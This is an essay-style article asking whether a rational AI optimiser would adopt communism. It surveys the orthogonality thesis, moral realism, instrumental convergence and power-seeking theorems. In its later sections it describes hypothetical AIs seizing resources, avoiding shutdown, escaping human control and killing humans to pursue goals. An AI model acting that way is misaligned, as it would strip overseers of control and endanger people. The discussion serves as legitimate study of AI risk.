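# Would an advanced AI be communist? Arguments that a rational optimiser would adopt a particular political system

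## What would it mean for an AI to be communist?

Some writers on artificial intelligence suggest that a sufficiently capable AI would favour one political economy, meaning one arrangement of ownership, production, distribution and political power. They usually name communism. In some versions, a very intelligent machine would recognise communist values as the right ones. In others, a planned economy would suit the machine's purposes whatever they were, or a machine that cared about everyone would share everything out equally. Opponents reply that intelligence does not determine a machine's values, or that property and trade would serve it better. Researchers have also begun to gather data relevant to the question by measuring the political opinions that existing AI systems express.

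The simplest version of the idea appears in a short exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI. A user called MP asked whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across all tasks, might have left-leaning ideas and ultimately be communist. MP guessed that people dislike centrally planned states because they don't trust any single party to decide for everyone. A machine smarter than any human could perhaps plan well, or at least believe it could. It might then conclude that things would go better if humans let it, rather than markets, allocate resources.

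One of the two people who answered found the remark about planning coherent and important, but thought the step from there to "left-leaning ideas" confused a mechanism with some vague politics. The other called the whole thing a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as dividing a word by a number. In this person's view, communism and capitalism are proposals for coordinating societies in which humans do most of the physical and intellectual work, so the distinction stops mattering under an AI that governs everything. A "communist" world under an all-knowing Big Brother would hardly differ from a "capitalist" one in which an all-knowing corporation had outcompeted everybody and owned everything.

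The comparison is hard to fault within its limits, since a person under either regime would have no say and no alternative. Whether the comparison settles MP's question depends on what "communist" means.

### Five features of a communist society

Communism here means a society in which people own the means of production in common rather than privately, production follows a plan, goods go to people according to need, and there are no classes and, eventually, no state. The means of production are things like land, factories, machinery and raw materials. They do not include toothbrushes or houses, and communists do not object to people owning those.

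Most of this comes from Karl Marx, who divided the society that would follow capitalism into two phases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism*, Marx's followers later called the lower phase "socialism". In this phase, society already owns the means of production and plans their use, but goods are still scarce, people still expect pay in proportion to what they contribute, and there is still a state, now controlled by the workers. In the higher phase, communism proper, goods are so abundant that rewards no longer depend on contribution, class conflict ends, and the state withers away because it has no conflict left to manage.

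Outside Marxist writing, "socialism" covers much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* defines it as requiring, at minimum, social, democratic control of most of the means of production. Some socialists would combine this with extensive markets and even profit-seeking firms. Social democracy, by contrast, leaves most productive property in private hands and uses taxes, regulation and public services to change how people fare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends classifying an economy by its dominant form of ownership, which would make a social democracy a capitalist country with a large public sector.

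The term "central planning" causes the most trouble in discussions of AI. It means that one authority decides what is produced and who receives it. Most communist programmes include it, but it is compatible with any ruler and any purpose. A dictator could plan an entire economy to fill a private treasury. Some socialists oppose both markets and central planning, and propose that local councils do the planning between them. MP's move from "could plan" to "communist" therefore adds four features beyond central planning.

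Left-leaning opinion is far from all of this. A language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks, may give answers to a political questionnaire that favour higher taxes on the rich, but many people who favour such taxes strongly oppose abolishing private property.

Of the five features, common ownership matters most in deciding whether Big Brother is communist. Owning something means having the rights to use it, control it, transfer it, draw income from it and keep others away from it. Whether ownership is common depends on who exercises those rights in practice. The Soviet constitution declared that the means of production belonged to all the people, but officials who answered to no electorate made the decisions. Both encyclopedias call this statism, not socialism.

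The same test applies to a machine. An AI that seized every factory and answered to nobody would have ended private ownership by people and replaced markets with a plan. It might even distribute food and housing strictly according to need. The society would still not be communist, because its members would control nothing and would live under a ruler. So the "type error" reply is right about Big Brother, but because that world lacks two of the five features rather than because of a confusion of categories.

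The reply goes too far if it is meant to cover every world with a very capable AI. People could in principle decide together what a plan should achieve and leave a machine to work out the plan and carry it out. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, wrote that under communism "the administration of things" would replace the government of persons, and the phrase fits such a machine rather well. There is serious doubt about whether people could keep control of an administrator so much more capable than themselves, but that doubt is about feasibility. The point about labour is stronger. If machines do all the work, the first half of Marx's slogan, "from each according to his ability", barely applies, though the second half, "to each according to his needs", still does. Someone or something must still decide who gets what.

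### Goals and the means to them

Arguments about what an AI would choose usually treat it as an optimiser, a system that chooses the actions it expects to best achieve its goals. Suppose a navigation app is choosing between a motorway, which takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, and a back road, which always takes 40. The app compares them using a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the optimiser prefers. If the number is the journey time in minutes with a minus sign in front, the motorway has an expected score of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−60) = −36 and the back road scores −40, so the app picks the motorway.

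Now suppose the driver has a train to catch in 45 minutes. A better rule for that driver gives 1 to any arrival in time and 0 to any late one. The motorway scores 0.8 and the back road scores 1, so the app picks the back road. The app uses the same map, traffic data and arithmetic as before, but a different utility function.

The example also shows the difference between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, here to be at the station on time. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal, such as crossing the bridge on the way. Drivers with different destinations may all need to cross the same bridge, even if none of them wants to cross it for its own sake.

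In the Marxist essay *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, published in the magazine *Cosmonaut*, Villarreal (2023) objects to modelling intelligence with a coherent utility function. Such a function requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people often break that rule, and Villarreal thinks this is good because it lets them revise their values as the world changes. On this account, a language model gets its aims from the identity that its makers and users give it in words, so a model told that it is a reporter answers as one. If so, an AI's politics would depend more on its instructions than on any calculation about the best society.

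That is a fair description of how chatbots behave, and a reason not to read too much into the optimiser model. The model is still the right one for testing the conjecture. Anyone who argues that a rational machine would settle on the best political economy must assume that the machine has a fixed standard of what is best, and a utility function is the simplest way to write that standard down.

### Three claims in one sentence

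With those terms in hand, "an advanced AI would be communist" turns out to be three different claims.

A communist AI may be one that holds communist values. Its final goals would include common ownership and distribution by need, and it would value these even where they reduced output. Anyone who expects this has to explain how the AI would come to hold such values, and in particular has to address the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

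Calling an AI communist may mean that it would find communist institutions, such as planning and common ownership, useful whatever it values. A machine that cared only about proving theorems might favour them because they would help it prove more theorems, even if it had no sympathy for workers or anyone else.

Or it may mean that a society with advanced AI would become communist whatever the AI wants. This is a claim about economics and history, in which the AI matters only as equipment.

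MP's question starts with a machine that is able to plan and ends with one that has left-leaning ideas. The first is a claim about usefulness and the second is about values. They are easy to confuse, but evidence for one seldom supports the other. A chatbot's answers to a questionnaire don't show whether planning works, and a proof that planning works would not show that the planner cared about need. Figures on how many jobs AI has replaced are not evidence for either claim.

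### Would automation bring communism by itself?

Marx made the claim about automation in *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his notebooks of 1857–58. He argued that capitalism undermines itself by mechanising. Employers profit from surplus labour, the hours people work beyond what it takes to support them. But they also install machinery that reduces the labour each product needs, until output depends mainly on science and the worker stands beside the process as "watchman and regulator". Hours of work then stop being a sensible measure of wealth, and production organised around that measure breaks down. By this stage machines could give everyone free time, but employers keep turning that time into more surplus labour, which ends in overproduction. Marx concluded that "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour".

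Spence (2019), in *Marx against Marx*, considers the passage odd and out of step with the main current of Marx's thought. The last step in its argument is the least secure, because workers have to take control of the machinery. Marx could assume that they had some leverage because he still thought their labour indispensable, but full automation removes that leverage.

In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, published in October, Villarreal (2026) accepts that machines able to do any human work are coming, probably by 2040, and expects them to bring "a new phase of class struggle" and a new economic logic. The earlier essay predicted that under capitalism, machines that never sleep would lower wages, lengthen working hours, and lead owners to dream of doing without workers altogether. Villarreal thinks class struggle, rather than the technology, decides the outcome.

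The blog No Set Gauge predicts instead that full automation would freeze the existing distribution of wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* explains the reasoning. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get richer by working. If everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same rate of return. Holdings of $1 million and $1,000 might both grow a hundredfold, but the first would still be a thousand times larger than the second. Governments that no longer depend on a skilled workforce would also have less reason to redistribute. The same post lists several ways the forecast could fail, including one it rates as pretty likely, in which governments stay in charge and voters tax the great fortunes until they level out. That outcome would still be closer to social democracy than to communism.

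None of this reasoning is about what an AI wants. Marx was thinking of spinning machines and locomotives, which want nothing, and the AIs in the No Set Gauge forecast could be perfectly obedient. A conclusion about the machines' own politics needs a further premise. *Free Robot Labour!* (Hughes, 2026) summarises a book in which the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly supplies one. Kelly argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could become genuine workers, that capitalists would have reason to keep them in precarious employment, and that they would then be comrades in the struggle for postcapitalism. This requires the agents to have interests that exploitation harms, and to act on them. Villarreal expects owners to prevent that, since whoever writes a machine's initial identity can write an obedient one. Kelly and Villarreal disagree about which goals the machines would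 have, and the extent of automation cannot settle that question.

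## Would greater intelligence lead an AI to one set of political values?

If the extent of automation cannot tell us what goals machines would have, perhaps their intelligence can. People sometimes reason their way out of prejudices they grew up with, and a machine far cleverer than any person could presumably go further. If one political creed is the right one, such a machine ought to reach it in the end. In steps, the argument runs:

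1. Some political values are correct, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which ones.
3. Any agent that sees that a value is correct is moved to act on it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would act on the correct political values.

Nothing in these steps is specific to communism. A communist who thinks common ownership is the correct value would conclude that the AI would be communist. A libertarian who starts from self-ownership and private property would conclude that it would abolish most taxes, and a conservative would conclude that it would protect the family and inherited institutions. Choosing between these conclusions requires showing which values are correct, which is a job for political philosophy and can't be done by pointing to the AI's intelligence.

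The first step also requires more than moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A moral realist may think that torture is wrong as a matter of fact and still think that the moral facts don't determine who should own the railways.

### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that an agent's intelligence and its final goals do not determine each other. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have any amount of that skill and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

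Bostrom cautioned that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither caveat rules out any of the usual political goals, since a machine with enough capacity to run an economy could also hold communist, libertarian or fascist aims.

The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. People who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could believe that common ownership is just and do nothing about it, so the third step of the argument fails.

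Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate, though. Even if some beliefs can, an AI might come to believe that private property is wrong and be somewhat motivated by that belief, but have a much stronger standing desire for paperclips. Or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such motivating beliefs, in which case the second step fails. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

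The orthogonality thesis can also be defended without taking a position on moral truth. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man might still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent recognises and obeys, a machine could lack the faculty for recognising them and still plan better than everyone else. So a believer in orthogonality can accept that some political values are correct. The thesis requires only that a highly intelligent agent could fail to discover or follow them.

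### Would a machine think its way out of a bad goal?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that even a machine this clever would not reject its goal as silly. In his example, something prompts a paperclip-making AI to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. By the same reasoning, a machine whose final goal was to uphold private property would judge the case for abolishing it by how much private property would be left afterwards.

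The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the paperclip goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker rewrites its own goal. In return, it offers a permanent, mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker complies because that way there will be more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue more generally that an AI might alter its utility function in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. Its intelligence would then influence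 its goals, but the direction of the change would depend on who it was dealing with. It might make itself sincerely communist or sincerely libertarian to match the powerful agents around it.

Greater intelligence could still change many political views, because they aren't final goals. Someone who supports public ownership because they think it will reduce poverty should drop the policy on learning that it won't. Bostrom says that intelligent agents will routinely revise their instrumental goals in this way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about ethics, notes that much apparent moral disagreement may really be disagreement about facts, which advanced AI could help to settle. Two AIs that both wanted to end poverty, and both knew all the relevant economics, might well agree about who should own the factories. This is probably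 what many people mean when they say that a smarter machine would see the merits of their politics. Such agreement is consistent with orthogonality, because the two AIs started with the same final goal. An AI that wanted paperclips could know the same economics and favour quite different institutions.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that believers in orthogonality use "intelligence" in two senses. They criticise a common argument that AI endangers humanity because a superintelligent machine would escape human control and could have any goal. They accept both premises, but for different kinds of intelligence. The first is true of a machine with general intelligence, which surpasses people at nearly everything. The second is true of a machine with instrumental intelligence, which is good at finding ways to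 reach a goal it already has. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to as well.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Those who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. A communist could similarly argue that a machine able to work out how to run an economy would also be able to consider whom the economy is for.

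Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no interest in following them. Häggström adds that intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. A machine that wants only to win at Go is correct to reject the claim that other things are more important, if "more important" means more important by the machine's own standard.

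That reply works only if "more important" has no meaning independent of the machine's goals, which a moral realist will deny. Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight but no moral motivation, and they think anyone who relies on that possibility has to argue for it. They have a point about the burden of proof, but their argument shows at most that a very capable machine would be able to reconsider its goals. It gives no reason to expect the machine to adopt any particular politics, and able people who have spent their lives thinking about property still disagree about it.

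### Moral realism and motivation

Häggström calls the realist's position the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires three disputed claims to be true together. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and moral internalism must hold in a form strong enough that any such agent who knows the true morality acts on it. Immanuel Kant held something close to this, since he thought greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) offers a recent version, in which an AI will depart from human values only where those values are mistaken, provided that there are objective moral truths and AIs are genuine agents.

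Häggström concedes that if the Tall Order holds, the paperclip maker would give up its goal of making paperclips. The earlier argument that it would keep this goal assumed that a machine can have a fixed goal of that kind, but the Tall Order implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine can't.

Philosophers are divided on the argument's premises. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured its opposite, externalism, on which a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). Dung expects realists to be more inclined to externalism than other philosophers are, which would make the true figure lower. Many internalists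 hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

Dung then argues that even strong internalism wouldn't help. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any urge to follow it. A strong internalist accepts that such a person could exist, but says that the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. So if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, or condemns exploitation and then exploits everyone, internalism implies only that its statements were insincere.

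This seems right, and it means a Kantian would have to show that nothing could become so good at planning without also acquiring the right goals. Showing that the machine lacks some deep kind of moral understanding isn't enough, because it might plan well without it.

Developers could also try to avoid the problem by building an AI that wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Such an AI would act on moral truths once it found them, even if externalism is true. Forethought distinguishes this desire from wanting a particular thing one believes is best, such as helping the poor. But the desire would come from the AI's developers, and a correct political morality would still have to exist for the AI to find it.

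There is also little reason to expect a true morality to resemble any existing party's programme. Häggström recalls a case Bostrom discussed in a later book, in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure, leaving neither private property nor people. Forethought expects that if moral realism is true, the correct view would strike most people as very weird and even alien. An Oxford University Press blog post (2015) raises the possibility that superintelligences will discover a cosmic purpose that transforms the desires of every rational agent, and questions whether the result would be friendly to us.

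If there are no moral facts, agreement looks even less likely. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even slightly different directions will have taken them far apart. Even two people who both became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. AIs that began with different goals would have less in common than two people do.

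### Do some values come with intelligence?

Perhaps intelligence and values develop together, so nobody could build an intelligent system without some values. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that people learn moral sensitivity alongside other abilities. If so, highly intelligent systems might acquire moral sensitivity by default. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that organisms evolved to learn what they need to survive and flourish.

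Dung's counter-evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward, and Railton could be right on that point. But human intelligence and values evolved together, and humans have still become communists, libertarians and monarchists, so whatever values come with intelligence don't seem to determine which political system a person favours.

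In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) rejects the idea that goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows, but also rejects a strong form of orthogonality, on which pairing a goal with high intelligence is no harder than specifying the goal. One reason for rejecting this form of orthogonality is that agents change the concepts they use to describe the world as they become more intelligent, and goals depend on concepts. Political goals seem especially exposed to this. A machine with the goal of abolishing class, or of protecting each person's property, would have to decide what "class" and "person" mean once most workers are programs that anyone can copy. Its goal would probably shift as it did so, but Taylor's argument doesn't imply that every machine's goal would shift to the same place.

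*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, predicts that competition would push AIs' values in a common direction, by favouring agents that value intelligence for its own sake. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, but doubts that one would last. Each time the machine revised its picture of the world, it would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip, while its rivals simply pursued more intelligence and more options. One commenter objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and the essay admits that a system with a dull goal might win early and shut out its competitors. The essay also denies that the winners would share human morality. Even if its prediction is correct, valuing intelligence does not imply communism or conservatism.

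Häggström, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an AI's changing final goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The views differ on where such paths can end. If orthogonality is true, they can end almost anywhere. Under the Tall Order, they all end at the true morality. There might also be a moderate number of end points, each reached by goals that start near it. Intelligence alone would make every advanced AI communist only if every end point were communist. If only some are, an AI's politics depends on where its goals began, and so largely on the people who built it.

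None of this proves the orthogonality thesis. In an earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström examined four lines of criticism, including moral realism and the messiness of human motives. He found them "far from conclusive" but enough to justify caution about predictions that rest on the thesis.

### Possible goals and likely goals

People can read too much into the orthogonality thesis even if it is true. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people conflate three claims. From weakest to strongest, these are that almost any goal could go with high intelligence, that there is a substantial chance AI will be unfriendly, and that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The post's author informally polled readers on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose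 an answer close to the strongest claim, though some may have misread the question.

Bostrom's arguments support only the modest claim. He said in a footnote to the original paper that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. He also allowed that we could predict a machine's goal from what its designers wanted, but only if they managed to build that goal into it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also makes only the modest claim that making an AI very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including "the objective moral good".

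For example, a manufacturer can put any engine in a car of any colour, yet most of the cars on a street may be grey. The fastest cars may even be mostly black because their buyers prefer black, even though horsepower has no effect on paint colour.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) overlooks this distinction. It found that modern language models mostly agreed with human judgements about situations from science fiction, and treated this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. The result is evidence about how current models are likely to behave, but it doesn't refute a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, accept that more capable models now tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and say that capable models without it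 don't show the same agreement.

Their own experiments may help explain why the argument from intelligence is so appealing. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, they found that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In some studies, participants rated an AI's morality, read that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent, and then rated it as more moral.

Training could produce a shared ideology, as it produces shared manners. If a few companies train their models on much the same text, and the people who grade the answers have similar politics, the models may all come to express one outlook. More capable models might even express it more consistently, because they learn more from the same training. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Different graders could have produced a different outlook in equally capable models, so the models' agreement would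 not be evidence that their outlook was correct.

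## Would a communist system be useful to an AI whatever its goals?

Agents with different goals may still need the same tools. Someone who fully accepts the orthogonality thesis can therefore argue that an advanced AI would choose planning and common ownership as means to its goal, whether that goal was paperclips, profits or human happiness.

### Means that suit almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which are tendencies they will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He listed drives towards self-improvement, self-protection, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

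Bostrom generalised this, arguing that some instrumental goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom dislikes calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. The goals on Bostrom's list are survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. None of these is a political institution, so anyone who wants to add communism has to argue for it.

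A means is convergent for a class of final goals if, by the standard of more than half of those goals, adopting it has higher expected utility than not adopting it. If the goals are running a bakery, running a hospital and running a cinema, a connection to the electricity grid is convergent, but a flour mill is not, because it helps only the bakery.

Many things are good to have but not worth pursuing, so the comparison has to include the effort and risk of bringing about a communist system. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, points out that being a billionaire would help with most people's aims, yet few people try to become one, because the attempt would take up their time and probably fail.

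The result also depends on whose goals the class includes. Bostrom gives the example of mechanised looms. They made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose them. An economic system could likewise serve one agent's goals efficiently and be disastrous for another's.

### The strongest argument for communism as a means

The argument goes roughly like this:

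1. Almost every goal takes resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.
2. Other owners will spend their resources on things the AI doesn't want, or refuse to part with them.
3. Separate owners also waste resources by duplicating one another's work and guarding against one another.
4. A sufficiently capable AI could take control of everything and run it by a single plan, at little cost to itself.
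5. So, whatever its goal, such an AI would end private ownership and plan production.
6. An economy with no private owners and a single plan is communist.

The argument is better than it may look. Bostrom explains why even an AI with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use further resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI will carry on as long as it has nothing better to do with the resources.

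The claim about rival owners also has support. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) observes that for almost any very specific objective, some people, companies, governments or other AIs will probably act against it. It may then be rational for an AI with that objective to take away their ability to act.

Step 4 assumes that one planner could do at least as well as markets, and that the AI would use fewer resources by taking things than by trading for them. Both assumptions are open to serious doubt, but even if they are true, the argument still fails at step 6, because it would have established only two of the five features of communism. Even the end of private ownership is doubtful in one sense, since an AI that holds everything for its own purposes is arguably still a private owner.

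### Five goals and five features

The table applies the test to five final goals, one feature of communism at a time. It assumes the AI can take resources easily and plan well, which is the most favourable case for the argument.

| Final goal | No private ownership | Common ownership | Planned production | Distribution by need | No classes or state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Helps: owners use metal for other things | Hurts: people would choose other products | Helps if the AI does the planning | Hurts, beyond the upkeep of workers it needs | Hurts: the AI has to rule |
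| The highest profit for one company | Hurts: profit requires owners | Hurts | Helps inside the company | Hurts: people in need may be unable to pay | Hurts: the company needs courts and shareholders |
| The greatest total well-being (a utilitarian AI) | Depends on the effect on well-being | Depends on the effect on well-being | Depends on the effect on well-being | Often helps | Depends on the effect on well-being |
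| Protecting everyone's property rights | Defeats the goal | Defeats the goal | Hurts: it overrides owners | Hurts if compulsory | Hurts: someone has to enforce the rights |
| Preserving wilderness | Helps on wild land | Hurts if the public wants to build there | Helps by limiting production | Makes little difference | Hurts: someone has to enforce the limits |

Under common ownership, people would jointly decide how to use the world's steel, and they would not choose to turn it all into paperclips. A workers' council that can refuse to hand over a steelworks would obstruct the paperclip maker as much as a shareholder with the same power.

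Distribution by need would be slightly more useful, but only for a while. As long as the paperclip maker relied on human workers, it would have a reason to feed them. It would give them only what they needed to do the work, and it would give pensioners nothing. When robots took over the work, it would stop providing for the workers too.

The AI would also create a class division, at least in the Marxist sense that one party controls production and everyone else doesn't. It could end that division by killing everyone else. If it then covered the planet in paperclips, there would be no private owners, classes or unmet needs, but there would also be no society that could be called communist.

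The utilitarian AI is different because its goal concerns people. It will often favour giving food to the hungry, since a meal does more for them than for someone who has just eaten. But it would accept whichever system of farm ownership produced the most well-being.

The goals of making a profit and protecting property rights are a problem even for the more modest claim that any AI would want to end private ownership and plan production, because both goals refer to ownership. An agent working for a company might want the company to buy all its competitors, but it would still need shareholders to receive the profit and customers with their own money.

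Strictly speaking, ending private ownership fails this test because it clearly helps with only two of the five goals. Planning does little better, since the company would use it only internally. These counts are weak evidence, though, because the list is hand-picked. Adding an AI that counts grains of sand and another that calculates digits of pi would shift the result towards planning by the AI, while adding more of the goals that businesses pay for would shift it back. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about mathematical work on this subject, which assumes next to nothing about the people who design AIs. We want to know how AIs will behave given the choices those people make.

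The usefulness of common ownership, distribution by need and the absence of classes depends less on which goals are listed. An AI that counts grains of sand or calculates pi has no lasting reason to let people own things, receive things or govern themselves, so adding more goals of that kind makes no difference. An AI has such a reason only if it has a final goal that concerns people.

### A model of resources

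Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with very different goals would seek resources or power. Their results bear on the first half of the argument for communism, which concludes that the AI would take control.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe divided into regions. An agent scores each region by the region's condition, and its total utility is the sum of the scores. In each round, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in them. Some actions yield more resources than they use, as building a solar panel eventually does.

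Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region where people live. If the region's resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal strategy involves taking some of them. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little. Say the region's condition can change the agent's total score by at most 5 points, and the agent can score at most 100 elsewhere without the region's resources. If taking them lets it score 108 elsewhere, it takes them, because 108 is more than 100 + 5. If taking them lets it score only 103 elsewhere, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

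Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It burns nearly everything in a region it doesn't care about, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip. In a region it does care about, it turns the bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted some other pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it in both kinds of region.

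This model does not represent ownership. The agent would strip private estates and collective farms in the same way, so the model supports the claim that the agent would take resources, but not that it would favour common ownership.

Some people reply that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space has far more resources, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the AI could take both. A square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, roughly 3 kilowatt-hours, so this is a good answer if collecting that energy takes few resources. But their model has only one real decision-maker, which in effect knows everything, and it handles other agents only by assuming that this decision-maker can predict the results of dealing with them. Bostrom also concedes that rivals of similar power complicate the case for unlimited acquisition in ways nobody fully understands.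 Human owners backed by armies, or by AIs of their own, might be such rivals.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take a more general approach. They use Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards usually counting for less. They define an agent's power in a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well it could do from there on. The formula is

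Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the outset, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit.

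For example, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay forever in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues then prove that agents tend to go where there are more options. Any reward function has many versions, one for each way of swapping its rewards between states. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the set another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either set by other routes, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these versions as the second. Being shut down leaves an agent with a single option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources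 at the expense of others.

Applied to politics, the theorem suggests that an AI would prefer a world where nobody can veto its use of the steelworks. Again, it makes no difference whether the veto belongs to shareholders or a workers' council.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a problem with counting options like this. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, but then we can no longer predict what it will do from the number of states.

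The same trick works for political systems. Someone who describes a communist world as a network of a thousand states and a capitalist world as a network of ten can use the theorem to show that most reward functions favour communism. Someone who prefers capitalism can swap the two numbers and get the opposite result.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. We could predict nothing about a single choice between two acts with different consequences. For example, the agent would be as likely to prefer nationalising every factory as leaving the factories alone.

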